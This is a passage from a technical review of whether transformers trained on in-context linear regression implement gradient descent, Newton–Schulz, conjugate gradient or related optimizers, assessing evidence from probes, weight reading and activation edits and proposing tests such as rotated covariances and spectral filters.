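The theorem describes the weights with the lowest training loss but doesn't prove that training finds them. Xue and colleagues trained looped transformers with softmax attention on a different task, following a chain of four lookups through a sequence. Accuracy on the training distribution was close to 100% with about two loops, while accuracy on held-out cases kept improving up to about 44 loops. This result doesn't carry over directly to a standard transformer, whose layers all have different weights and can each learn their own correction. The 64-layer networks that Liu and colleagues trained still stalled.

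### What the failures rule out

These results rule out an exact general solver. For standard transformers, the limit on multiplication rules one out in principle, and the experiments show that problems begin close to the training range. In Naim and colleagues' test, doubling the range of the coefficients should have raised the squared error fourfold, but the error rose more than 4,000-fold.

Evidence that a transformer implements a solver doesn't rule out an approximate solver that works only on the training range. Lutz and colleagues read an iterative algorithm from the weights of their linear-attention networks, yet those networks appeared to fail on prompts with an unusually large λmax. Similarly, the small network that mainly uses the closed-form least-squares formula divides accurately only while certain numbers stay tiny, and Hagiwara has not tested it on queries outside the training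 distribution.

The label-scaling failures narrow the claim, however. If a GPT-2-style network takes gradient or Newton-like steps, their arithmetic can be accurate only near the scale of its training data, so we can't predict much about its behavior on unfamiliar prompts from the classical method. We would also expect failure outside the training range from a network that takes no optimizer steps and has simply fitted a smooth function from prompts to answers.

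## How much do similarity scores and probes prove?

A network's failures outside its training range don't show what it computes inside that range. To find out, researchers compare its predictions with those of known methods, probe its hidden states, read its weights or edit its intermediate results. Each approach can rule out some candidate optimizers, but none has yet singled out a single one in a standard transformer.

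### Matching the predictions

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* compares trained transformers with several textbook methods. The main network had 16 layers and solved noiseless problems in eight dimensions. Akyürek and colleagues measured the average squared difference between its predictions and each method's, divided by the number of dimensions. They also compared the network's induced weights with each method's weight vector. At almost every prompt length, the squared difference from least squares was below 0.01. Nearest-neighbour averages, one step of gradient descent and one pass of online gradient descent were all much further from the network.

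With noisy labels, the network's predictions matched ridge regression most closely. The researchers tried five ratios of the noise variance to the variance of the hidden weights, from 0 to 4/9. Each time, the best-fitting ridge penalty equaled this ratio. On prompts with fewer examples than dimensions and a ratio of 4/9, the squared difference from the network's predictions was 0.00006 for ridge regression with the matching penalty and 0.004 for least squares.

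The precise match mostly shows that training succeeded. Ridge regression with that penalty is the best possible predictor for this data, so a network that trains well enough will approach the same predictions however it computes them. The comparison rules out methods that never reach those predictions, such as nearest-neighbour averaging, but can't distinguish between methods that do. It also included gradient descent only as a single step or a single pass, so the network may still be using gradient descent with many steps.

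In the same experiments, networks also came close to ridge regression with only 16 numbers per token in eight dimensions and 32 in sixteen. The Sherman–Morrison construction stores a whole inverse matrix in a token, which takes 36 distinct numbers in eight dimensions and 136 in sixteen, so the networks were not using it in that form.

The other result is that the network's predictions were not fully linear in the query x when the prompt had fewer examples than dimensions, though they became more linear as the prompt grew. After any number of steps, every candidate predicts w·x for some weight vector w, so its predictions are always linear in x. The network therefore can't have been running any of the candidates exactly on short prompts.

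### One method can resemble several

Akyürek and colleagues also varied the depth, this time without noise. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. They call these changes "algorithmic phase transitions".

But a single algorithm that runs for longer would produce the same sequence. Take the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 9 and ŵ = (1, 1). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 passes close to each of these reference methods in turn:

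| Gradient steps | Weight vector | Closest reference method | Its weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.90) | One gradient step | (0.10, 0.90) |
| 10 | (0.65, 1.00) | Ridge regression, penalty 0.5 | (0.67, 0.95) |
| 23 | (0.91, 1.00) | Ridge regression, penalty 0.1 | (0.91, 0.99) |
| 60 | (0.998, 1.00) | Least squares | (1, 1) |

Newton–Schulz iteration started from 0.1 times the identity covers the same path in about six iterations. We would therefore expect the shift with depth if extra layers carry out extra steps of some iterative method, but we can't tell from it which method.

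### Choosing the number of steps

Fu and colleagues get more evidence from output matching by comparing intermediate layers as well as the last one. But they pick the best-matching number of steps for each layer, which adds a free parameter per layer. If they had fixed the number in advance, say at three steps per layer, a low score would be evidence against the candidate algorithm. Because they choose the number to fit, a candidate can score well at a layer if its predictions after any number of steps are close to that layer's.

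When Newton–Schulz iteration starts from αI, this freedom makes the score useless for distinguishing it from gradient descent. Gradient descent passes through the same weight vectors, so if it runs for long enough, its best score can never be lower than that of Newton–Schulz, even when the network does run Newton–Schulz. For the αS start that Fu and colleagues use, the same is true of gradient descent with the preconditioner αS, which they did not test.

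The remaining evidence is how the step counts grow from layer to layer. This growth can rule out one step of plain gradient descent per layer, but the comparison with GD++ showed that it can't identify which operation produces that rate.

The cosine similarity they use also ignores the length of vectors, so a network that always predicted half the correct value would get a perfect score for its induced weights. The squared differences that Akyürek and colleagues used would reveal the error.

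### Prompts that force a chosen answer

Methods that agree on ordinary prompts can disagree sharply on unusual ones. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) compare models on such prompts in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They alter one or more examples in a prompt until a model outputs a value they have chosen, then check whether the altered prompt produces the same output in another model or method.

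The two-example prompt from the one-layer construction shows why this can work. Its labels are 2 and 3, and one gradient step predicts 2.75. Changing the second label to 12.67 raises that prediction to 10, while least squares predicts 23.3 on the same altered prompt. An attack transfers only if the other method gives the altered example about the same influence on the prediction.

Anwar and colleagues ran such attacks on prompts with 40 examples in 20 dimensions. Attacks designed for a single layer of linear attention, which takes one gradient step, failed on GPT-2-style networks. Attacks also transferred poorly between these networks and least squares. They transferred well between small GPT-2-style networks but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random seed, even though their accuracy on ordinary prompts was similar.

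Anwar and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may have learned different algorithms, but the same algorithm with different approximation errors could also explain the result. Transformers' arithmetic is accurate only near the range of their training data, and an attack can push a prompt outside that range. The comparison also included only two classical methods, one gradient step and exact least squares, so it doesn't test Newton–Schulz, GD++ or gradient descent with many steps.

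The researchers also trained networks to resist the attacks, and training against changes to a few examples protected them against changes to more. Most of the candidates make predictions that are linear in the labels, so changing one label by enough can force any output, unless that label has no influence on the query. A network that reliably resists such changes must therefore be computing something other than these candidates.

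### What the probes found

Matching outputs don't show which intermediate steps a network computes, so Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on a network that solved four-dimensional problems. The probes had to predict either the moment vector Xᵀy or the least-squares weight vector ŵ. Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe took a weighted average of the hidden states across positions and passed it through either a linear map or an MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units.

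The probes recovered both quantities accurately from the deeper layers but not from the input layer. Xᵀy became readable at around layer 7 and ŵ at around layer 12. The MLP probe did better than the linear one in both cases, so the network, unlike the constructions in the same paper, doesn't store these quantities as linear functions of its hidden state.

As a control, the researchers trained a second transformer on problems where every entry of w was always 1, so it could ignore the labels and add up the query's coordinates. When they then gave it prompts with random weight vectors, as in the main experiment, probes recovered the targets much less accurately. Together with the probes' failure at the input layer, this makes it unlikely that the probes computed the targets entirely on their own. The main network combines inputs and labels into something close to Xᵀy and ŵ.

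The probes found Xᵀy first and ŵ later, but every candidate would produce that order, because each one multiplies Xᵀy by some function of S and the result approaches ŵ or its ridge version. With four or more noiseless examples, ŵ also equals the true w, which any accurate network has to approximate in some way.

We can learn more from where the probes found ŵ than from the fact that they found it. They read it mainly from the latest label's token or, once there were enough examples to determine w, evenly from the fourth and later label tokens. In the networks that update labels instead of weights, an example's token holds only its own input and residual, which aren't enough to recover ŵ. The result therefore seems to favour a network that writes some summary of all the earlier examples into each label token, though it doesn't show how the network computes that summary.

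### A readable quantity can be a by-product

A network may also contain a quantity that it doesn't use. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, give a clear example. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity of a simple oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. They considered three numerical methods that could make this prediction, each with its own intermediate quantity. With A as the matrix that defines the motion and Δt as the time step, these were:

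- AΔt for the linear multistep method, which combines several past time steps.
- Powers of AΔt for a Taylor expansion.
- The matrix exponential exp(AΔt), which maps one time step exactly to the next.

Linear probes found all three quantities, and the best probes explained 66%, 67% and 84% of their variance, respectively. More accurate networks generally encoded all three better. These results alone could have supported any of the methods. Kantamneni and colleagues then created artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone, and probes recovered the other two quantities about as well as from the real network. The three quantities are functions of one another, so a network that stores one also carries information about the others.

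To test which method the networks used, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one reconstructed from a single quantity and let the network continue. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than a simple baseline, compared with 11 for each of the other methods, and the errors were about ten times smaller. The evidence was much weaker when the oscillator also had friction.

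The successful test is good evidence that these networks store the matrix exponential exp(AΔt) before they make a prediction, but it is weaker evidence about how they calculate it. A network that summed enough terms of the Taylor series and then applied the result would also store exp(AΔt). An experiment that edited ŵ in a regression network would have the same limitation.

### Reading the weights

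Examining a network's weights can reveal a calculation that can't be detected from its outputs. Lutz and colleagues used the weights to extract GD++ from linear-attention networks, and Hagiwara used them to find a closed-form solution in a small network with one input variable. The approach can therefore distinguish iterative methods from direct ones and find methods that nobody had listed as candidates.

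Reading the algorithm from the weights works in these networks because the weights correspond to it almost directly. Each head of linear attention depends on just two matrix products, one for the scores and one for the values. In Lutz and colleagues' networks, the entries of each token are also numbers from the problem itself, so a nonzero matrix entry has a direct meaning, such as "add this multiple of the label". With one head per layer and no MLP, multiplying out the layers gives an explicit polynomial.

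GPT-2-style networks have none of these advantages. A learned embedding spreads each input over a hidden vector of 256 numbers, so no single entry holds the label. The 12-layer network has 96 heads, which can share one operation or cancel each other's errors, as the pairs of opposed softmax heads do in a single layer. A softmax head's computation also depends on the size of its scores, so the same weights can act as a gradient step on small inputs and as a kernel smoother on large ones. The MLPs add thousands of hidden units, and many different settings of their weights compute nearly the same function. Scale factors can also move between layers, which was already a problem with five layers of linear attention.

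Pruning and simplifying a network can reduce its number of parts, but researchers then have to show that the simplified network computes its answer in the same way as the original. A low loss doesn't show this, because networks that use different algorithms can have the same loss. Comparing hidden states layer by layer, as Lutz and colleagues did, is a stronger check.

### Editing the intermediate results

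Few studies of in-context regression have changed a hypothesised intermediate quantity and predicted what the output should become. The main one is also by Kantamneni and colleagues, who used regression to develop their methods for the oscillator. They trained 25 transformers on y = wx, with a single input variable, no noise and up to 65 points per prompt. The models had one to five layers, one attention head and no layer normalization, and represented each token with 2 to 32 numbers.

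For each network, they fitted a linear map from w and w² to the hidden state. They then replaced the hidden state with the one this map gives for w = 0.5, whatever the prompt's true w was. Dividing the network's prediction by the query gives the slope it used. The edit moved this slope to 0.5 in 4 of the 25 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. Some networks encoded w² instead of w, and in these the slope moved to 0.5 on some prompts and to −0.5 on others.

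The four successes show that those networks compute their predictions from a stored w. The failures are harder to interpret. Many of the smaller networks had no readable w to edit. As Kantamneni and colleagues point out, a network can also predict y₂ from one example without forming w, by multiplying y₁ by x₂/x₁. Replacing the whole hidden state also removes anything else the later layers need, so the edit could fail even in a network that uses w.

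This task also can't separate the candidate optimizers, because with one input variable, S is a single number and the condition number is always 1. One noiseless example gives w by division, Newton's method and conjugate gradient both finish in one step, and preconditioning is unnecessary. No published experiment appears to have edited an estimate of S⁻¹, a residual or a search direction in a GPT-2-style network trained on regression in many dimensions.

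Work on language models offers better experimental designs. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies models that track a state through a series of moves. It edits the part of the residual stream that seems to hold the current state, leaves the visible token unchanged, and checks whether the model works out the next state from the edited value. It chooses the layer and position on separate data before the test, so the edit can't be picked because it happened to work in the test. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) also measures whether an edit leaves unrelated properties unchanged. In a regression network, the same check would test whether an edit meant to change w also changes how the network processes the query, which it shouldn't.

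### When several explanations pass the same test

Even an intervention that works perfectly may not single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check almost every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

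- They listed every part of the network that computes XOR on its own, and found 85. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.
- They took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could play the role of each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each match by swapping in values from runs on other inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In total, 159 matches passed every test, with some for each algorithm.

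The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of matches from the second search rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one.

These results don't carry over directly to regression. XOR has only four possible inputs, and each intermediate value is either 0 or 1, so a wrong algorithm can pass by luck. An optimizer's intermediate quantities are real numbers, and a correct account has to predict how far the output moves after edits of many sizes and directions. That should rule out far more wrong algorithms, though nobody has counted how many would remain.

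The test also depends on how freely researchers may translate hidden states into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some translation makes the two match perfectly. They also trained flexible translations for language models with random weights, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. The match was 100% even though an untrained model can't do the task, because a flexible enough translation carries out the algorithm itself.

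Restricting the translation to linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some small recurrent networks don't, though it identifies no such case in a pretrained large language model. The choice matters in practice for in-context regression, where nonlinear probes for Xᵀy and ŵ worked better than linear ones. A linear edit may miss the quantity the network uses, while a nonlinear edit could seem to confirm the wrong optimizer. Running the same search on an untrained network would at least show how much of the match comes from the translation.

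*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes such cases as underdetermination, where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence and we can choose between them only by making further assumptions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. Two accounts that give the same predictions are equally useful for predicting when a network will fail, but not for determining whether it holds an estimate of S⁻¹.

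He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how much evidence a claim about a network's mechanism needs. Let D be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. To keep the chance of a false claim below α, an experiment that is sure to confirm a true one needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D

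trials. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. Ten iterations of Newton–Schulz from αI and 1,024 steps of gradient descent give identical predictions on every prompt, so D is zero for any experiment that records only the final prediction. It can become positive once the experiment also records or edits what happens in between.

The same work shows that internal tests can give firm answers about large models. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, such as the claim that a given number of attention heads is enough to carry the answer. These claims are about where a network holds information, which is easier to establish than which algorithm produced it.

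Networks that behave alike can differ internally. Thirty recurrent networks all reached 100% accuracy on the same task, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the key variable had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In language models, changing only the random seed changed the number of attention heads needed from two to three at one threshold. The evidence for Newton-like convergence in GPT-2-style networks comes from a few training runs, and even a complete account of one of those networks might not hold for a network trained with a different seed.

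## Which tests would tell the candidates apart?

Several candidates reach the same final answer, so a useful test needs prompts, or edits to the network, for which the candidates' formulas predict different numbers. Five tests meet this requirement. Researchers have already rotated the covariance of trained networks and trained networks that can't update their inputs. The other tests are proposals, though earlier experiments include parts of them.

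The tests work best when the eigenvalues of S are known exactly. Gaussian sampling spreads them out, but an experimenter can set them by building the inputs as X = QDVᵀ, where D is diagonal and holds the square roots of the chosen eigenvalues, Q has orthonormal columns, and V is a new random rotation for each prompt. This construction needs at least as many examples as dimensions. Except in the rotation test, the network should also train on such prompts, with eigenvalues that vary from prompt to prompt. Otherwise it may fail only because its arithmetic is inaccurate outside the training range.

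### Measure the spectral filter

Cosine similarity reduces a whole weight vector to one number. A more informative test is to write each layer's induced weights in terms of the eigenvectors of S and compute the fraction of ŵ still missing in each direction. The table gives these fractions for eigenvalues 1, 10 and 100. A negative entry means the method has overshot.

| Method | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
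|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 16 steps of size 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Newton–Schulz, 4 iterations from 0.01·I | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Newton–Schulz, 7 iterations from S/λmax² | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0 |
| GD++, 4 layers | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 6.25 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Chebyshev, 4 steps | 0.75 | −0.57 | 0.75 |
| Conjugate gradient, 2 steps, ŵ = (1, 1, 1) | 0.89 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

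The middle eigenvalue is the most useful for telling gradient descent from ridge regression. The two nearly agree at 1, even if a readout rescales the ridge answer to be exact at 100. At 10, gradient descent has recovered 81% of ŵ and the rescaled ridge answer 65%. A spectrum with only two values, like the one Fu and colleagues used, would not show this difference.

After the first Newton–Schulz iteration, the missing fraction is always a square, so it can't be negative, whether the method starts from a multiple of I or of S. A clearly negative value in a later layer therefore rules out both versions, unless the readout produced it by combining earlier predictions.

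Conjugate gradient is the only method in the table whose filter depends on the labels. With ŵ = (1, 1, 1), its first step leaves 0.99, 0.90 and −0.01. With ŵ = (10, 1, 0.1) and the same inputs, it leaves 0.97, 0.73 and −1.70. An experimenter can therefore test for conjugate gradient by changing only the labels and checking whether the filter changes.

The test doesn't separate GD++ from gradient descent well. With the constants used earlier, four layers of GD++ have almost the same filter as 19 gradient steps (0.83, 0.14 and 0), and five layers resemble about 44 steps. The matching number of gradient steps grows about 2.3-fold per layer here, compared with exactly twofold per iteration of Newton–Schulz. This difference in growth rate doesn't identify the method if a layer can run more than one iteration or if training produces other constants.

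Fu and colleagues have already done most of the work for this test, and they report the same observation when they use distance instead of cosine similarity. But they did not split the induced weights by eigenvector, and no one appears to have published such a measurement on a trained transformer. A network's predictions may not be linear in the query on short prompts, so it is worth checking how good the linear fit is before interpreting the filter.

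### Compare with conjugate gradient on the same prompt

A layer that updates only the labels multiplies by S once. (For the first layer, that product is Xᵀy, which equals Sŵ.) L such layers therefore can't fit a prompt's own examples better than L steps of conjugate gradient, which has the lowest loss of any Krylov method. The test is as follows:

1. Recover the induced weights w̃ from the last layer.
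2. Compute the error (w̃ − ŵ)ᵀS(w̃ − ŵ). Without label noise, this is the squared error of w̃ on the prompt's examples.
3. Run L steps of conjugate gradient on the same prompt in high precision and compute the same error.

If the network's error is lower than that of conjugate gradient run for one step per layer, the network uses more than one product with S per layer, or an equivalent shortcut. This test depends on which error is measured, because conjugate gradient isn't optimal for the error on new queries.

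This comparison is much fairer than one with constant-step gradient descent, because a network can't win just by learning a good step size for each layer. Retrained readouts don't help it either, because a combination of Krylov answers is another Krylov answer of no higher degree.

A network can beat a classical optimizer by learning during training which directions matter. Dutta and Sra's four-layer networks with learned preconditioners often beat conjugate gradient because the input covariance stayed the same throughout training. To prevent this, the experimenter should draw new covariance eigenvectors for every prompt and sample the weight vector w from a standard Gaussian.

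For κ = 100 and 12 products, an exercise in Chewi's notes gives the polynomial with the best worst-case factor over the whole interval. That factor is

2 / (q¹² + q⁻¹²) ≈ 0.18, with q = 11/9

Here the error is the square root of the quantity in step 2. In the worst case, twelve gradient steps of the best constant size multiply the error by 0.79. Conjugate gradient does better than 0.18 on most prompts, so the comparison has to be made prompt by prompt. To make the problem as hard as possible, the experimenter can use the 13 eigenvalues where this polynomial reaches its largest absolute value. For some choice of labels, conjugate gradient then achieves exactly 0.18.

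A network could run Newton–Schulz and still fail to beat this limit. Starting from S/λmax², Newton–Schulz leaves 66% of the slowest component after 12 iterations, and its worst-case factor drops below conjugate gradient's only at the 15th. Starting from I/λmax, it drops below at the sixth iteration, and GD++ does so at about the fifth layer. Beating the limit therefore counts against all Krylov methods with one product per layer, but failing to beat it doesn't count against Newton–Schulz at one iteration per layer.

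The published comparisons don't settle this. Fu and colleagues used cosine similarity and what seems to be a numerically imprecise run of conjugate gradient. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026) reports that a trained transformer's error curve differs from those of gradient descent and conjugate gradient with the same number of iterations. That difference would rule out an exact match with either method, but ruling out the whole family would require the network's error to be lower than theirs in the right norm.

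### Rotate the covariance

A fixed preconditioner depends on the directions in which the training inputs varied. Suppose the training covariance Σ has eigenvalues 100 and 1, prompts are very long, and the network has learned A = Σ⁻¹. One step then gives the exact answer. Now rotate the covariance by an angle θ, to Σ′. Each step multiplies the error by I − Σ⁻¹Σ′, and the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹Σ′ are μ and 1/μ, where

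μ + 1/μ = 2 + 98.01 sin²θ

The method diverges once μ exceeds 2, which happens at a rotation of only 4.1°. At 10°, each step multiplies part of the error by −3.7, so four steps magnify that part about 200 times.

A rotation doesn't affect gradient descent, conjugate gradient, Newton–Schulz or GD++ without a stored matrix, because it doesn't change the eigenvalues of S. One exception is a prompt-dependent method whose preconditioner is the inverse of the diagonal of S. A 45° rotation makes the two diagonal entries equal, which turns the method into plain gradient descent, so it loses its advantage but still converges.

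Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) ran this test on deep linear attention in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*. They trained models on one covariance and then rotated it by increasing amounts, which raised the loss at every depth. Their formula for the loss after L layers contains the same matrix, (I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)ᴸ.

When training uses a new rotation of the covariance for every prompt, the learned matrix stays a multiple of the identity, so the model runs plain gradient descent. More layers then keep helping however long the prompts are, whereas one layer is enough when the covariance is fixed and the prompts are very long. But the simplified model in this analysis can't update its inputs, which GD++ requires, so the result doesn't show that a less restricted network would learn gradient descent.

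A network could also pass the rotation test because its training was too short. According to Bordelon and colleagues' equations for training on a fixed covariance, the time needed to learn the right scaling for a direction is inversely proportional to the cube of the variance in that direction, if w is equally likely to point in any direction. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would take a million times longer. Until the network learns the right scaling, the stored matrix is too small in that direction, and a rotation slows the method down instead of making it diverge. These equations describe gradient flow, and optimizers used in practice may behave differently.

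Failing the test doesn't rule out GD++ either. Ahn and colleagues found that GD++ networks trained on one covariance also store multiples of Σ⁻¹. They also compared models of one to four layers with gradient descent, with and without the preconditioner Σ⁻¹. The comparison used the training covariance, for which a stored inverse works well.

For GPT-2-style networks, the evidence is less direct. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* describes an early experiment by Garg and colleagues in which the input covariance had random eigenvectors and eigenvalues proportional to 1/i², giving a condition number of 400 in 20 dimensions. But their network had trained on inputs with identity covariance. The best fixed preconditioner for those inputs is a multiple of the identity, which rotation doesn't change, so the experiment tests how the network handles poor conditioning.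 Fu and colleagues trained a network with new eigenvectors for every prompt, and its accuracy on those prompts is good evidence against a single fixed preconditioner.

A better experiment would train one GPT-2-style network on a fixed covariance and another on rotated ones, then test both at small rotation angles. At 10°, inputs are only about twice as large as in training along the direction that varied least. At 90° they are ten times as large, so a network could fail for reasons unrelated to preconditioning. If the error also grows from layer to layer by roughly the predicted factor, a stored preconditioner is a much more likely explanation than inaccurate arithmetic.

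### Change the number of distinct eigenvalues

Conjugate gradient's convergence depends on the whole spectrum, so another test is to keep the condition number at 100 and vary the number of distinct eigenvalues of S. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error tenfold.

| Method | 2 distinct eigenvalues | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | 2 | At most 5 | At most 15 |
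| Gradient descent, best constant step | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Newton–Schulz from αI, best α | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| GD++, constants used earlier | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If a network runs one step of conjugate gradient per layer, its error should drop sharply at layer 2 when there are two distinct eigenvalues, and much later when there are 20. If it runs Newton–Schulz or GD++, the error should drop at the same layer regardless of the number of distinct eigenvalues.

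The test should measure the error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, not the average loss. Adding eigenvalues also changes how many directions converge slowly, which can change the average loss for every method. The labels must also depend on every direction, because conjugate gradient needs one step fewer for each distinct eigenvalue missing from the starting residual, as Dolean and Tabeart point out. If one is missing, a problem with three distinct eigenvalues can take only two steps.

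Two layers of gradient descent with learned step sizes of 1 and 1/100 can imitate conjugate gradient if the eigenvalues are always 1 and 100. But if the larger eigenvalue changes to 50, the same two layers multiply the error in that direction by −24.5, while conjugate gradient still finishes in two steps. The test therefore has to vary the values of the eigenvalues as well as their number.

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, prove that this kind of overfitting can be severe. For some training distributions, a linear-attention network with separate layers can reach zero training loss, yet its error on slightly different covariances grows exponentially with depth. They also trained models on two, five or nine input variances between 1 and 8, then tested them on variances shifted by up to 0.5. Looped models performed better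 than models with separate layers, especially when training used only two variances.

A simpler variation, based on the same work, changes only the overall scale from prompt to prompt. The researchers gave each prompt the covariance sI, with s drawn between 1 and an upper limit of 2, 4 or 8. Networks that updated only the labels needed more layers as the range widened. Conjugate gradient wouldn't need more, because it calculates its step lengths from the prompt. A GPT-2-style network that needs no extra layers for a wider range is therefore unlikely to be using step sizes stored in its weights.

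There appears to be no published experiment that varies the number of eigenvalue clusters for a trained transformer.

### Block updates to the inputs

GD++ is fast because it improves the conditioning of the inputs. If an experimenter restores the original inputs after each layer and lets the label updates continue, the network should slow to the rate of gradient descent. With κ = 100, ten layers would then leave 90% of the slowest component of the error, instead of less than a millionth.

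The experimenter also has to reset the step sizes to 1/λmax, since they grow 2.25-fold per layer with the constants used earlier. If the experimenter restores the original inputs but lets the step sizes keep growing, the updates become far too large. In a direction whose eigenvalue is 0.9 times λmax, the error after five layers would be 74 times its starting value. So a breakdown under this edit wouldn't contradict the GD++ explanation. An experimenter who reads the step sizes η_ℓ from the weights can predict how the error changes in each direction by multiplying the factors 1 − η_ℓλ across layers.

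Restoring xⱼ would have no effect on Newton–Schulz, however, because Fu and colleagues' construction never changes the stored xⱼ. It changes only Txⱼ, where T is the current estimate of S⁻¹. Freezing Txⱼ too would stop both the estimate and the predictions from improving. Neither edit should affect gradient descent that updates only the labels.

The edit is easy in linear attention, but in a GPT-2-style network the experimenter first has to locate the inputs. One could run each prompt twice, with labels y and then −y, and average the hidden states. For GD++ in linear attention, the label entries cancel and the input entries remain. In a softmax network, averaging would separate inputs from labels only approximately, and later layers might store the same information in a different form. Before using the edit, an experimenter would have to check that it leaves a single gradient step intact.

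So far, researchers have mostly blocked input updates during training. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that networks restricted to label updates need a depth of order √κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue across all allowed prompts. The lower bound for unrestricted attention is only of order log κ. Both bounds hold for linear and ReLU attention, and a Chebyshev construction matches the √κ bound. This supports the predicted slowdown, but a network trained without input updates may have learned a different method from one that trained with them and had them blocked afterward.

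*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* reports a measurement from a trained network whose layers do change the examples. The median condition number of the Gram matrix fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. The update extracted from the network transforms the examples and labels in the same way, so the correct weight vector stays the same. This update reproduced the network's predictions with an R² above 0.98. These results make input conditioning a strong candidate for this network. The blocking test could add direct evidence that the network's accuracy depends on the conditioning, but no one appears to have published such a test on an already trained regression network.

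### What each candidate predicts

The table assumes noiseless labels and one step, iteration or GD++ layer per network layer. "Beats conjugate gradient" refers to the worst case at κ = 100.

| Candidate | Spectral filter | Beats conjugate gradient? | Rotated covariance | Fewer distinct eigenvalues | Input updates blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, constant step | (1 − ηλ)ᵏ | No | No change | No change | No change |
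| Separate step sizes or momentum | Polynomial of degree k; can be negative | No | No change | Faster only if trained on those eigenvalues | No change |
| Fixed preconditioner | Depends on direction as well as λ | Possible on the training covariance | Slows down or diverges | Depends on the stored matrix | No change |
| Conjugate gradient | Changes with the labels | Equals it | No change | Faster | No change |
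| Newton–Schulz from I/λmax | (1 − λ/λmax)^(2ᵏ) | From iteration 6 | No change | No change | Stops improving if its estimate of S⁻¹ is frozen |
| Newton–Schulz from S/λmax² | (1 − λ²/λmax²)^(2ᵏ) | From iteration 15 | No change | No change | Stops improving if its estimate of S⁻¹ is frozen |
| GD++ | Close to gradient descent at first, with a fast-growing step count | From about layer 5 | No change, unless it also stores a preconditioner | No change | Gradient-descent rate if step sizes are reset |

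Some pairs give identical predictions on every prompt, so no test of the final output can separate them:

- k iterations of Newton–Schulz from αI, and 2ᵏ gradient steps of size α.
- k iterations of Newton–Schulz from αS, and 2ᵏ gradient steps with the preconditioner αS.
- Conjugate gradient, and BFGS with exact line search and an identity starting matrix.
- Gradient descent that stores a weight vector, and gradient descent that stores residuals.
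- GD++, and the version that updates an explicit weight vector, which Lutz and colleagues proved equivalent.

Predictions from intermediate layers help distinguish the candidates in the two Newton–Schulz pairs if we assume a limit on how many gradient steps fit into one layer. In each of the other three pairs, the candidates make the same predictions after every step, so only an edit inside the network could tell them apart. For example, if a network stores residuals, changing one partway through should affect the remaining steps exactly as changing the corresponding example's label would. A network that stores only a weight vector and the original labels has no residual to change.

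## Does any of this describe language models trained on text?

The tests above require knowing the prompt's Gram matrix S. A prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat* has no such matrix, and researchers haven't agreed on what weight vector or loss it would define. So anyone who claims a language model runs gradient descent on this prompt has to specify which weights change and which loss falls.

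One version of the claim is about a small model encoded in the activations, as in the regression experiments. Another is that reading the examples has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model itself, which means training its weights further on those examples. Most of the dispute about pretrained models concerns the fine-tuning version, and the evidence for it is weak.

### What differs from the regression experiments

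Shen and colleagues stress that language models, unlike the regression networks, aren't trained specifically on the tasks researchers later test them on. The prompt also plays a different role. In regression, twenty noiseless examples are enough to determine a 20-dimensional weight vector. A language model given two French–English pairs must already have learned in training that *chien* means *dog*, and the pairs mostly indicate which task to do. Blaine, who runs the discussion group AI Safety Tokyo, makes this argument in the Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* (online by May 2023).

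The architecture also matters, because the causal mask in GPT-style models limits each example's token to information from that example and earlier ones. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this mask turns the gradient descent construction into online gradient descent with a step size that doesn't shrink, which may never reach the optimum. For two examples with input 1 and labels 1 and 3, online gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 moves the weight w from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.75. In the reverse order, it moves w to 1.5 and then to 1.25. Least squares gives 2 in both cases. But a mask doesn't force this outcome, since the masked networks that Garg and colleagues trained came close to least squares.

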